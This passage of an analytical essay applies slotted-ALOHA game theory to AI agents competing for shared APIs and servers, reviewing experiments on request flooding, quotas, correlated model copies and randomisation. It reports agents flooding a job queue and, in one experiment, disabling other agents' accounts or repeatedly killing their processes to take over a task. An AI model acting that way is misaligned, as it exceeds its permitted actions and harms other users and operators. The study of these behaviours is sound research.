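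A low penalty for failure does much less harm if one request always gets through. MacKenzie and Wicker also analysed a receiver that captures one of the overlapping packets, which is equivalent to a server that accepts one request per slot and refuses the rest. As the penalty falls towards zero, everyone sends in every slot, and one packet still gets through each time. With ten agents and a penalty of c = 0.1, each agent benefits from calling such a server in every slot, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1 outweighs a nine-in-ten chance of losing 0.1. Throughput is then 1, compared with 0.21 on the radio channel.

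Capture can help selfish senders even when it is less reliable. In *Slotted Aloha with priorities and random power*, Altman, Barman and colleagues let senders pick their transmission power at random, which makes capture more likely. They found that this benefits both competing and cooperating senders.

Selfish calling does reduce throughput at a server if refusals use up capacity. If a refusal takes a tenth as much work as a served call and c is again 0.1, agents gain by adding calls until there are about 5.5 per slot. By then, throughput has fallen to about 0.5.

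### Wi-Fi stations that shorten their wait

A Wi-Fi station draws its own random countdown, so a user who alters its software can shorten the countdown. *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, by Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, warned that this would become more tempting as network adapters became easier to reprogram.

In Bianchi's model, if nine stations in the earlier ten-station example follow the standard rule while the tenth always draws from a window of 8 instead of starting at 32, the tenth sends about 52% of the successful packets, roughly ten times as many as each of the others. Successful packets still take up about 82% of the time, compared with 83% when every station follows the rule, so here too the rule-breaking is barely visible in the total. If all ten stations use a fixed window of 8, successful packets take up only about 26% of the time.

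Čagalj and colleagues found two families of equilibria when selfish stations choose their contention windows once, and in one family the network always collapses. This gives even cheaters a reason to restrain themselves, provided they expect to share the channel again.

### Rules enforced by punishment

If the same sharers meet repeatedly, they can punish one that sends too often. Take ten sharers with c = 0.1 who have agreed on p = 0.1. A cheater that sends in every slot earns ten times its normal 0.033 per slot until the others notice. Suppose they then switch to the equal equilibrium of the one-slot game, where everyone earns 0. The cheater now earns 0.033 less per slot than if everyone had kept to the rule. To make cheating unprofitable, the punishment must last more than nine times as long as the cheating went unnoticed. *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in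 Wireless Networks* (2010) uses repeated games like this to develop protocols in which no node gains by breaking the rule.

Cheating is hard to detect. Sharers can't tell from a collision who sent, and honest sharers sometimes look greedy by chance. A sharer that sends with probability 0.1 in each slot will send in all of three given consecutive slots one time in a thousand. So a group that punishes quickly will sometimes punish honest sharers, and the punishment hurts everyone, including those who impose it.

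*CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* avoids part of this problem by assuming that all nodes can see who made each successful transmission. Agents that call an API can't normally see one another's calls. The service can, so it is better placed to enforce a rule. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* describes a radio version of this idea, called intervention, in which the network's manager monitors the users and interferes with their transmissions if they send too often. A service can do much the same by suspending an account.

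Designers may also be able to create a rule that selfish sharers want to follow. *Adversarial Contention Resolution Games* (2023) studies players who each want to send a packet with minimal delay, and presents efficient deterministic algorithms that are also equilibria.

### A flooded job queue

These results describe what selfish sharers would do if they worked out their best strategy. AI agents might not do this, and the evidence on how they behave is mixed.

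In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

This looks like what the random-access game predicts when c is close to zero. By that reasoning, such persistence would be worthwhile only if the loss from a failed request were less than about 1/20,500 of the value of an accepted job. Such a small loss is plausible because once an agent has written a program to make the requests, the model doesn't have to process each one.

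But Anthropic doesn't report how much an agent lost when a request failed, or whether anyone varied that loss to see how the agents responded. The agents may have flooded the queue without considering the others. Anthropic presents the case as an example of similar agents making the same choice, which is a different explanation from self-interest.

The report also omits the number of agents, the system's capacity, the length of the run, the model and the prompt. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much useful work the flood prevented. At 30 requests a second, one program would need about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests, and ten programs would need a little over two. With ten programs, the system would have accepted a job roughly every 68 seconds. If it ran one job at a time and each took about a minute, it was working at nearly full capacity, and the extra requests did little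 harm. But if it could have run thousands of jobs in that time, the flood may have blocked most of them. It is also unclear how the 117 jobs were divided among the agents, which could have been anything from equal shares to one agent getting them all.

Agents can also do things that the game leaves out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Some disabled the other agents' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the other agents' processes. Many runs ended with one agent locking the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up. Both endings resemble the monopoly outcome, but a radio terminal can't take over the channel by switching off the other terminals.

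### Asking for too much

Huang and colleagues, who simulated the contest for cheap GPU hours, also tested agents that chose how much of a resource to request. Five agents shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (20 trillion operations per second). In each of five rounds, each agent could request 2 to 8 teraflops. If the total was 20 or less, each agent received what it requested. If the total exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)², so the agents together received less than 20 teraflops.

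If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one then raises its request to 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2 and half the server's power is wasted. Within the allowed range, a larger request always gives an agent more, whatever the others ask for, so agents that cared only about their own results should all ask for 8.

The researchers gave the agents two goals, doing high-quality work and avoiding an overload, and tried three prompts: one that put quality first, one that put avoiding an overload first, and one that didn't rank the goals. Total requests exceeded the limit under all three, even though after each round the agents received a report on allocations and how far the server had reduced them. Some agents consistently refused to ask for less.

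Overloads were less severe when the prompt put the system first or set no priority than when it put the agent's own work first. The result is weak evidence for the selfish equilibrium in particular, because agents that gave the system some weight still overloaded it. The test was also small, with three repetitions of each condition.

### Agents that held back

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found more restraint. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it.

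In the basic example, two agents each value the whole resource at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the resource, worth 1, leaving it with 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9. Either could then gain by bidding more, so the low bids last only if both agents forgo that gain.

Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. With a different prompt and ten rounds to play, they lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 against the other agent's 0.2 and received a third of the resource. It still earned 0.57, more than at the equilibrium, and decided to stay at 0.1 to encourage the other agent to match it.

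This shows that language-model agents can hold back without exchanging messages, but the prompt helped them a great deal. It included an explanation that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids, and advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids from the other side and punish high ones. When the prompt mentioned many rounds but included no such advice, agents changed their behaviour slowly and the outcome depended on their opening moves.

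Restraint also depended on what the agents could see. In games with more players, they cooperated when they could see each agent's action, but behaved somewhat erratically when they could see only the total. The total is enough for an agent to calculate its own payoff, but it doesn't show who is holding back. An agent that calls a busy API usually knows even less.

In a related game, two agents each chose a quantity, and a larger total reduced the profit per unit for both. The equilibrium quantity was 5 each, but their combined profit was highest at 3.75 each. After the agents had settled at 3.75, the researchers made one of them jump to 5.625. The other raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent had cut back. Self-enforcing protocols rely on this kind of punishment. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached, and in that round the agent chose whatever quantity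 was most profitable.

The difference from Anthropic's job queue could have several causes. A high bid always cost the bidder money, whereas an agent may have given up almost nothing by making an extra job request. The bidding agents could also see one another's choices and had advice on how to cooperate. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changed only what agents give up by asking for more.

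### Retry choices and wording

In the random-access game, a sharer's choice depends only on payoffs and on what others are likely to do. Language models can also respond to how the choice is described. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this with software tasks such as creating an issue or publishing a release. The agent couldn't tell whether the service had carried out its request, because the call had timed out.

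In some tests, the agent could retry safely by reusing the original request's *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The researchers then added a second key without this protection and varied only its description. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When they called it an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40. Two other models from the same family, Sol and Terra, made the safe choice every time.

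The order of the options also affected how often the models retried. In a separate test without keys, Terra chose to retry in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list and in 97% when it came later. For the older GPT-5.4, the rates were 58% and 85% when the prompt omitted a line describing the evidence as weak. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, so it may not appear elsewhere.

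RetryBench shows that an agent's request probability can depend on the text around the decision as well as on the penalty for failure. An operator who raised that penalty couldn't assume that agents would respond as the formula predicts. However, RetryBench doesn't test how agents share a busy service, because its agents faced timeouts instead of refusals, made one decision each and had no competitors.

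### Charging for failed requests

In the game, one remedy for excessive demand is to raise c by charging for failures. The best charge depends little on the number of sharers. On a radio channel, the c that leads selfish sharers to choose the best p is 1 for two sharers, 0.69 for five, 0.63 for ten and 0.59 for a hundred, while the best p falls from 0.5 to 0.01. An operator could therefore set one charge without knowing how many agents were active. The agents wouldn't need to know either, since each could watch its own success rate and call less often when it fell below the break-even point.

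Services that count refused requests against the caller's quota already penalize failures, since a failed call can leave the agent with one fewer call later. If ten agents share a quota, though, the loss is spread over all of them, and each has about a tenth of the incentive to avoid failed calls.

A charge has several drawbacks:

- **It can take away everything the agents gain.** In the equal equilibrium, ten agents with c = 0.63 complete 0.387 calls per slot and pay charges worth exactly as much. Unlike wasted battery power, this money isn't lost, and the operator could return it through lower fixed fees.
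- **It can reduce throughput.** At a server that refuses excess calls at no cost to itself, ten agents with c = 0.1 call in every slot and throughput is 1. Raising c to 1 makes them call less often, and throughput falls to 0.84.
- **It can punish agents for the service's own faults.** An agent whose call fails because a server has crashed did nothing wrong, and the operator shouldn't profit from the crash. Charging only for calls above a published limit would avoid this.
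- **It doesn't rule out a monopoly.** One agent can still call all the time while the rest give up, and a higher charge gives the others even more reason to stay silent.

In addition, c depends on the value of a completed call, which the operator doesn't know and which varies between agents. The same charge may stop a hobbyist's agent from calling while barely affecting one that handles a bank's payments.

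The game's predictions also become strange when costs differ. Suppose two agents share a radio channel, and a failure costs one of them 1 and the other 0.1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the agent with the higher cost calls with probability 0.91 and the other with probability 0.5, because each agent's probability of calling has to make the other agent indifferent between calling and staying silent. Raising one agent's charge would thus make the other agent call less, which few operators would expect of real agents. Inaltekin and colleagues also show that a very large number of transmitters can all choose at random in equilibrium only if nearly all have almost the same cost of failure. Agents from many developers are unlikely to have such similar costs, so the formula for equal sharers is a poor basis for setting an exact charge.

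The developer also pays for the calls the agent makes, so a charge on the monthly bill affects the agent only if the developer changes its code or tells it about the charge. The RetryBench results suggest that some models might respond to the wording of that message as much as to the amount.

### Limiting each agent's requests

A quota on each agent restricts demand more directly. If ten agents on a radio-like channel could each call in at most a tenth of the slots, selfish agents that lose little from a failed call would use their full allowance. If they spread their calls randomly, throughput would be the highest possible with equal random access. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, a limit of 4 teraflops per agent would have prevented every overload. They concluded that prompts alone weren't enough and that such systems may need hard constraints or stronger coordination.

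A quota also penalizes failed requests, but only when the quota is nearly used up. An agent with 50 jobs and 100 permitted requests an hour can waste half its requests and still finish every job. If it has 100 jobs, each wasted request leaves one undone. An agent that doesn't know how much work is coming may not know which case it is in.

Fixed quotas, like timetables, waste capacity when demand is uneven. Letting agents save unused requests would help, but several agents might then use their saved requests at the same time.

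Quotas are also easy to evade if an agent can be copied. Anthropic points out that an agent can be "forked or repurposed at will", so a developer who needs more requests could start ten copies and claim ten allowances. A service can count requests by account instead, but this works only if accounts are hard to create. A charge for each failed request is harder to avoid by copying, because the developer pays for every copy's failures.

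## Independence and agents that reason alike

If a developer starts ten copies of an agent, the copies may all call a tool at the same moment. Slotted ALOHA's throughput formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that senders choose independently when to transmit.

### The same rule and the same draw

Ten terminals can all follow the same rule, sending with probability 0.1 in each slot, without harm as long as each makes its own random draw. If they shared one draw per slot, average demand would still be one request per slot, but all ten would send in a tenth of the slots and none in the rest, so nothing would ever get through.

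The *correlation* ρ between two sharers is 0 if their choices are independent and 1 if they always make the same choice. If N sharers each send with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of requests per slot has a variance of

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to explain why AI agents might overload a shared resource. For ten sharers at p = 0.1, the variance is 0.9 if they are independent, 1.71 if ρ is 0.1, and 9 if they always act identically. Dependence is harmful only if it makes sharers send together, and it can also reduce the variance. Under a perfect timetable, exactly one sharer sends in each slot, so the variance is zero and ρ is −1/9.

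In a simple model of a radio channel, all the agents copy a single draw with probability ρ in each slot, and otherwise they draw separately. The correlation between any two agents is then ρ. When they copy a draw, they all transmit or all stay silent, so no transmission succeeds. Throughput for ten agents therefore falls from 0.387 to 0.387(1 − ρ).

At p = 0.1, the throughput of a server that refuses excess calls also falls, from 0.651 when agents draw independently to 0.1 when they all copy one draw. A server that queues calls would still serve every call, but with longer waits.

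Throughput can be zero even when the average correlation between agents is low. Suppose the ten agents are five pairs of copies, and the two agents in each pair share a draw. No call ever gets through, because an agent that calls always collides with its copy. Only 5 of the 45 possible pairs are correlated, so the average correlation is 0.11. Under the simple model, the same average correlation would give a throughput of 0.344.

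Agents that make separate random choices can still act together if something they share changes the odds. If a status message makes every agent almost certain to call in one slot and almost certain to wait in the next, their choices will match. This matters for language-model agents because many of them may read the same messages and interpret them the same way.

### The El Farol game

Several experiments on this problem use a game named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the version that Brian Arthur published in 1994, people repeatedly decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) notes that the game assumes everyone wants to go and that they all decide simultaneously and independently.

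*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) attributes the game's influence to the way Arthur's players predict attendance from experience instead of calculating an equilibrium. A prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all the players expect an empty bar, they all go. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments with a similar game, in which people chose whether to enter a market of limited size. The total number of entrants still came close to the efficient level, although individuals' choices remained hard to predict.

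The El Farol game differs from ALOHA in that an agent can gain by staying away. In Mori and Johnson's version, an agent gains 1 if it goes and attendance is within capacity, or if it stays away and the bar is overcrowded. Otherwise it loses 1. An ALOHA terminal that stays silent scores 0 whatever the others do. An agent that holds back from a busy API also gains nothing from the others' failures, so it has less reason to hold back than an El Farol player does.

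### Too many requests or too much agreement

Mori and Johnson report 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. The agents knew the capacity and how many agents there were, and could see attendance over the last five to ten rounds, but couldn't communicate. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by independent coin flips would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

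Their explanation is that agents with similar reasoning find the same patterns in a short history and then make their requests at the same time. They suggest that this effect may be stronger in more capable models.

But the agents may have requested the resource too often. An overload takes at least three requests, so if demand had averaged two per round, overloads could have occurred in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely the agents' choices matched. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, so their average demand must have exceeded capacity. Four independent agents would produce that rate if each requested with probability 0.74, and would produce the smaller models' rate with probability of about 0.64. Four agents that all copied one draw would need a probability of 0.725 to match the larger models, almost the same as independent agents, so the overload rate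 doesn't show whether the cause was excess demand or synchrony.

Measured correlations are more informative. Mori and Johnson calculated an effective number of independent agents. For a group of three, it ranges from 1 if their choices always match to 3 if they are uncorrelated. The table gives this number for groups of three with a capacity of one. All three language-model agents in a group received the same personality prompt. The third column is the request probability that would cause the same overload rate if the agents were independent.

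| Agents | Rounds overloaded | Equivalent p | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| Risk-averse | 25% | 0.33 | 2.95 |
| Contrarian | 70% | 0.64 | 2.88 |
| Trend-following | 81% | 0.72 | 2.95 |
| Optimistic | 89% | 0.79 | 2.98 |

By this measure, the language-model agents were no more correlated than coin flips. The prompts seem to have changed how often agents made requests. For instance, the optimistic agents' prompt told them to expect the bar wouldn't be too crowded.

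The measure could miss some synchrony because it counts an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with the others. The researchers also randomly flipped some agents' choices, which weakens any correlation. Mori and Johnson caution that agents requesting about 90% of the time behave almost identically, whatever their correlation. Such agents act alike because they all request so often, not because their random choices are linked, so lowering their request probability would help more than improving their randomness.

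Self-interest doesn't explain the high demand either. If three agents each go with probability 0.74, a fourth that goes will find the bar within capacity only 17% of the time, so it would do much better to stay away.

The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. Mori and Johnson recorded the share of rounds in which each agent made a request and the system was overloaded. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies an average share of at least 0.54. Mori and Johnson also sorted the study's 154 agents into three clusters. Of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models, 19 fell into a cluster of 42 whose average share was only 0.206. Even if the other 23 agents in that cluster had shares of zero and the twentieth agent had a share of one, the 20 agents would average about 0.48. The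 figures therefore conflict if the 72.5% comes from those runs.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak for other reasons too. The runs differed in their personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the result. They give no confidence intervals. Their larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models available in late 2026.

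### Seven small models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents running language models small enough for a phone or a car (124 to 410 million parameters). Each model predicted demand from the number of requests in each recent round. Code outside the model turned the prediction into a request probability and used it to decide at random whether the agent made a request.

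Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Independent coin flips, with a request probability of C/N.
2. Identical models that adjust their behaviour by trial and error.
3. Different models that don't adjust.
4. Different models that do.
5. Different models that adjust and also form groups with similar agents.

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, coin flips caused the fewest overloads and identical models that learned caused the most. When capacity was more than about 60% of the number of agents, the two most sophisticated levels almost never caused overloads, while coin flips still did.

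Johnson attributes this reversal to group size. The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner, and a group does less damage when the capacity is large enough for all its members.

A simpler explanation is that the coin flips were the only level designed to match demand to capacity. When each of seven agents makes a request with probability C/N, where C is capacity and N is the number of agents, they cause an overload in 26% of rounds at a capacity of one and 34% at a capacity of six. At the grouped level, three or four agents made requests even when capacity was ample. Seven agents that ignored capacity and each flipped a fair coin would behave similarly. They would overload a capacity of one in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured for the grouped agents, and a capacity of six in less than 1%. They would cause more overloads than the C/N coin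 flips when capacity is less than half the number of agents, and fewer when it is more than half.

The starting conditions may have contributed to this. Each agent had a setting from 0 to 1 for how strongly it followed or opposed its model's prediction. These settings began evenly spaced, so if the models' predictions agreed, about half the agents would make a request, regardless of capacity.

The ranking also depends on counting only overloads. With a capacity of six and three or four requests per round, two or three units go unused. And the coin flips used C and N, which the other agents didn't know. The experiment is therefore better evidence that matching the request probability to capacity helps than that intelligence is generally a disadvantage.

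### Agents in lockstep

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports much clearer synchrony. In one test, 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had a job to complete. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. After each round, every agent saw how many requests each server had received, accepted and refused.

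All 12 groups behaved identically. In each, all 16 agents chose server A in the first round. The ten that A refused then switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting after that returned to A. Each group took four rounds to finish work that the two servers could have done in two. When the researchers hid the request counts, most of the refused agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

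In another test, nine agents had one round left to use the same two servers. A status report wrongly listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record showing that A had just served a request. In all 24 trials with the fullest instructions, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A. They completed six jobs, although the servers could have handled eight. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at A, but would have been certain to succeed if it had been the only one to choose B.

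To separate the effect of the rule from that of the draw, the researchers then gave each agent a number, with no instructions for using it. In some groups everyone had the same number, and in others the numbers differed, but across the experiment each number appeared equally often in both conditions. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers spread their requests over both servers and completed more jobs. The overall proportion of agents choosing each server barely changed, so the loss here came from agents making the same choice at the same time, not from sending requests too often.

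Seeing more of what others have done can make such synchrony worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model play the El Farol bar game with room for seven. The group's total payoff tended to fall as agents saw more of one another's past choices. Agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen others do, and attendance swung up and down. Herds formed similarly in Mitzenmacher's load-balancing simulations, when many tasks used the same old information. However, Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and one game of this type, and they had adjusted the game to produce such swings.

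### When copies need to differ

Agents can duplicate one another's choices even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Multiple agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on the subject, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm of agents had to create something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers (programs that render images) or compilers that can compile themselves. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

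None of those agents had a particular reason to differ. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether giving agents a reason to differ would help. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward only if their answer differed from another participant's.

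| Pair | Same answer, no reward for differing | Same answer, rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. Many of the models reasoned that they should pick something obscure, which doesn't help if every copy picks the same obscure answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time.

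Copies of a model can also make the same next choice after a failure. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two agents collect eight balls. The agents could pick up balls only if they chose different ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, they never completed the task. After each collision, both agents reconsidered in the same way and chose the same ball again. Labelling one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't help by itself, because the labels didn't determine who should take which ball. Two radio terminals that collide and retry after the same fixed wait will likewise collide again.

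Some newer models do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves. Games that rewarded the copies for choosing differently were the hardest, and several small open models came close to the worst possible result. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium score in nearly all the games, including those that rewarded matching choices. The two copies were labeled Player 1 and Player 2, which may have helped them choose differently. Agents calling an API normally have no such labels. The researchers didn't test Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna in groups of four or more, where most of the other models did worse.

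Exact copies may be unusual outside the laboratory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) notes that agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. Ballestero and colleagues found that different models agreed only a third as often as copies when rewarded for differing. Ten agents from ten developers should therefore be less correlated than ten from one developer, though perhaps still more correlated than ten people.

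### Why temperature is not a coin flip

Raising a language model's temperature wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because temperature doesn't set the probability of an action such as calling a tool. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread across those tokens.

Suppose an agent has to answer "call" or "wait", and its model gives "call" a probability of 0.99. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the probability of "call" falls to 0.91. It never falls below 0.5 at any higher temperature, so no setting could make this agent call with probability 0.1. The ten copies would draw separately, but at T = 2 an average of about nine would call in each slot.

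Actions are usually harder to control than this, because an action can take many tokens and a model often reasons before it answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reasoning may determine the choice before the model writes its answer. Randomness in the last step then has little effect on the choice.

Experiments with temperature fit this account. In Ballestero and colleagues' study, the lowest temperatures made copies agree more often, while the highest brought no statistically significant improvement over the default. Yuan and colleagues found that higher temperatures separated their two agents on some steps but not reliably. Temperature also can't correct an average demand that is too high, which seems to have been the main problem in Mori and Johnson's experiments.

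### Tests of randomisation

Even with the right probability of calling, say 0.1, an agent still has to randomize its calls at that rate. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without help, and showing a model its earlier choices didn't solve the problem.

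Averages can make models look more random than they are. Foster also had the models play a game in which each player should choose each action half the time, and varied which action came first in the prompt. When the two players' prizes were evenly balanced, each of the three commercial models picked the first-listed action in at least 348 of 360 replies. Each action got about half the choices over all the prompts because each came first equally often, but ten copies given the same prompt would nearly all have chosen the same action. An operator who measured only how often agents called on average could also think their choices were more random than they were.

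The models also didn't choose actions with the equilibrium probabilities. When Foster raised one player's prize for a particular action, that player's equilibrium probability of choosing it stayed at one half. With the largest prize, the models chose it at least 95% of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment. This is further reason to doubt the random-access game's prediction that agents that lose different amounts from failure will each adjust to the others' losses.

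Gu and colleagues gave models a task in which an agent had to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, while an attacker looked for the one it inspected least. The attacker would have succeeded 75% of the time against perfect randomisation, but at least 96% of the time against three recent Gemini models. In the researchers' other tests, changing the temperature and other sampling settings didn't make models sample accurately.

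Training may be part of the cause. When asked for a random digit without first reasoning, two models trained to reason each put about two thirds of the probability on a single digit. The versions without that later training gave each digit a probability of about 5% to 14%. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models could describe a fair coin but not simulate its flips, and that their bias changed with the phrasing of the request.

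### Random numbers from outside the model

Foster found, as did Gu and colleagues, that models can use a random number supplied from outside. For example, an agent that should call with probability 0.1 can take a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and call if it is below 0.1. With a random-number tool, Foster's models came much closer to the stated probabilities. Most remained exploitable in the game, because accurate random draws don't help an agent that has chosen the wrong probability.

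Letting the model write its own random-number code is less reliable. Such code starts from a *seed*, and two programs with the same seed produce the same sequence. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the software environment appeared to reset the seed each time, so separate runs gave the same answer. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, but some did not, and runs that started at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Agents that start together after an outage face this risk when they most need different waiting times.

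A developer can usually keep the model out of retry decisions. Ordinary retry code can add its own random jitter, and if each copy has a different seed, the waits will be independent even if the agents reason identically. This doesn't help with choices the model still makes, such as when to start a task or which of two servers to use. For those, the developer could have the model choose a probability and let ordinary code make the random draw, as Mori and Johnson recommend.

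Thinking alike can help agents once they have something to tell them apart. Yuan and colleagues told their agents to work out from the shared scene how to divide the targets, and then take the part that matched their role. The agents succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict each other's choices. Similarly, ten copies numbered 0 to 9 could work out the same timetable and call in turn without exchanging a message. They would need to know how many agents there were and which number each one had. Agents from ten separate developers normally don't know either.

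## Agents that learn when to send

If ten agents without numbers each learned from experience which of their calls succeed, they might still end up taking turns, or one agent might end up calling all the time. Slotted ALOHA covers neither case because it assumes a fixed rule for when to call, and agents that learn change their rule as they go.

### Three kinds of learning

An AI agent can learn in at least three ways, and results for one say little about the others.

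- **Learning during training.** Developers adjust a model's parameters before they release it. If nothing changes afterwards, the other sharers face a fixed rule, although it may be a complicated one.
- **Learning while running.** A program updates a few stored numbers, or a whole neural network, after each success or failure. Most of the radio experiments study this kind.
- **Reading recent history.** A language model's parameters usually stay the same while it works, but its past failures appear in the text it reads before its next decision. It may call less often after three refusals, but no update rule ties its request probability to its results. Mori and Johnson's language models, for example, didn't settle on suitable coin flips in the bar game.

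### A bandit learner

The simplest learners that update while running are *bandits*. A bandit repeatedly picks one of a few actions, observes the reward for that action only, and shifts towards actions that have given high rewards. On a shared channel, the actions are sending and staying silent.

Many bandits keep an estimate Q of what each action is worth. After an action earns reward r, the estimate becomes Q + α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.1, a success earns 1, a collision earns −1, and an agent's estimate for sending is 0.2. If its next call succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. If the call collides, the estimate falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08.

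If silence is worth 0, an agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate will send whenever its estimate for sending is above 0. Some bandit algorithms instead turn their estimates into probabilities, so a small change in an estimate only slightly changes how often the agent sends. Which rule the agents use can determine whether they split the channel or one of them takes it over.

### How one success can lead to a monopoly

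Zhao and Dai (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Random Access*, studied bandits that always pick the action with the highest estimated reward. Each sharer has one action for sending and L identical actions for staying silent. A successful send earns 1 and anything else earns 0. All estimates start at 0 and sharers break ties at random, so at first each sharer sends with probability 1/(L + 1).

Eventually one sharer sends alone, and that single lucky slot gives it a permanent monopoly. If α is 0.5, its estimate for sending rises to 0.5 while its estimates for silence stay at 0, so it sends in every slot from then on. A collision halves the estimate for sending but never brings it down to 0. No other sharer can succeed, because every other attempt collides with this sharer's.

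Total throughput depends on how often the other agents try to send. It approaches 1 when L is large, because they hardly ever send, and is much lower when L is small, because they often interrupt the monopolist.

Zhao and Dai break up the monopoly by resetting an estimate to 0 once it falls to a threshold. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, a sharer whose estimate is close to 1 gives up its claim after four collisions in a row. A higher threshold makes the shares more equal over short periods but leaves more slots without a success.

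They also tried rewarding every sharer whenever anyone succeeds. The silent sharers then learn that staying silent brings a reward, so they stop interrupting the sender. To give others a turn, every sharer resets its estimates after a set number of slots. If each turn lasted 100 slots, 100 sharers would waste only about two slots between turns, and throughput would be about 0.98.

Shared rewards work much better than individual ones when fairness matters. For 100 sharers and a fairness index of at least 0.99 over ten million slots, the highest throughput was 0.998 with shared rewards and 0.915 with individual ones. But shared rewards require every sharer to know about every success. An API would have to notify all the agents, including those of competing developers, of each call it served.

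### Four bandits on one channel

Szczech and colleagues ran the closest test of whether learning agents rediscover slotted ALOHA. Their agents always had something to send and learned independently, without exchanging messages or training beforehand. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for silence and −1 for a collision. Each run lasted 30,000 slots, and the results are averages over the last 3,000 slots of each of five runs.

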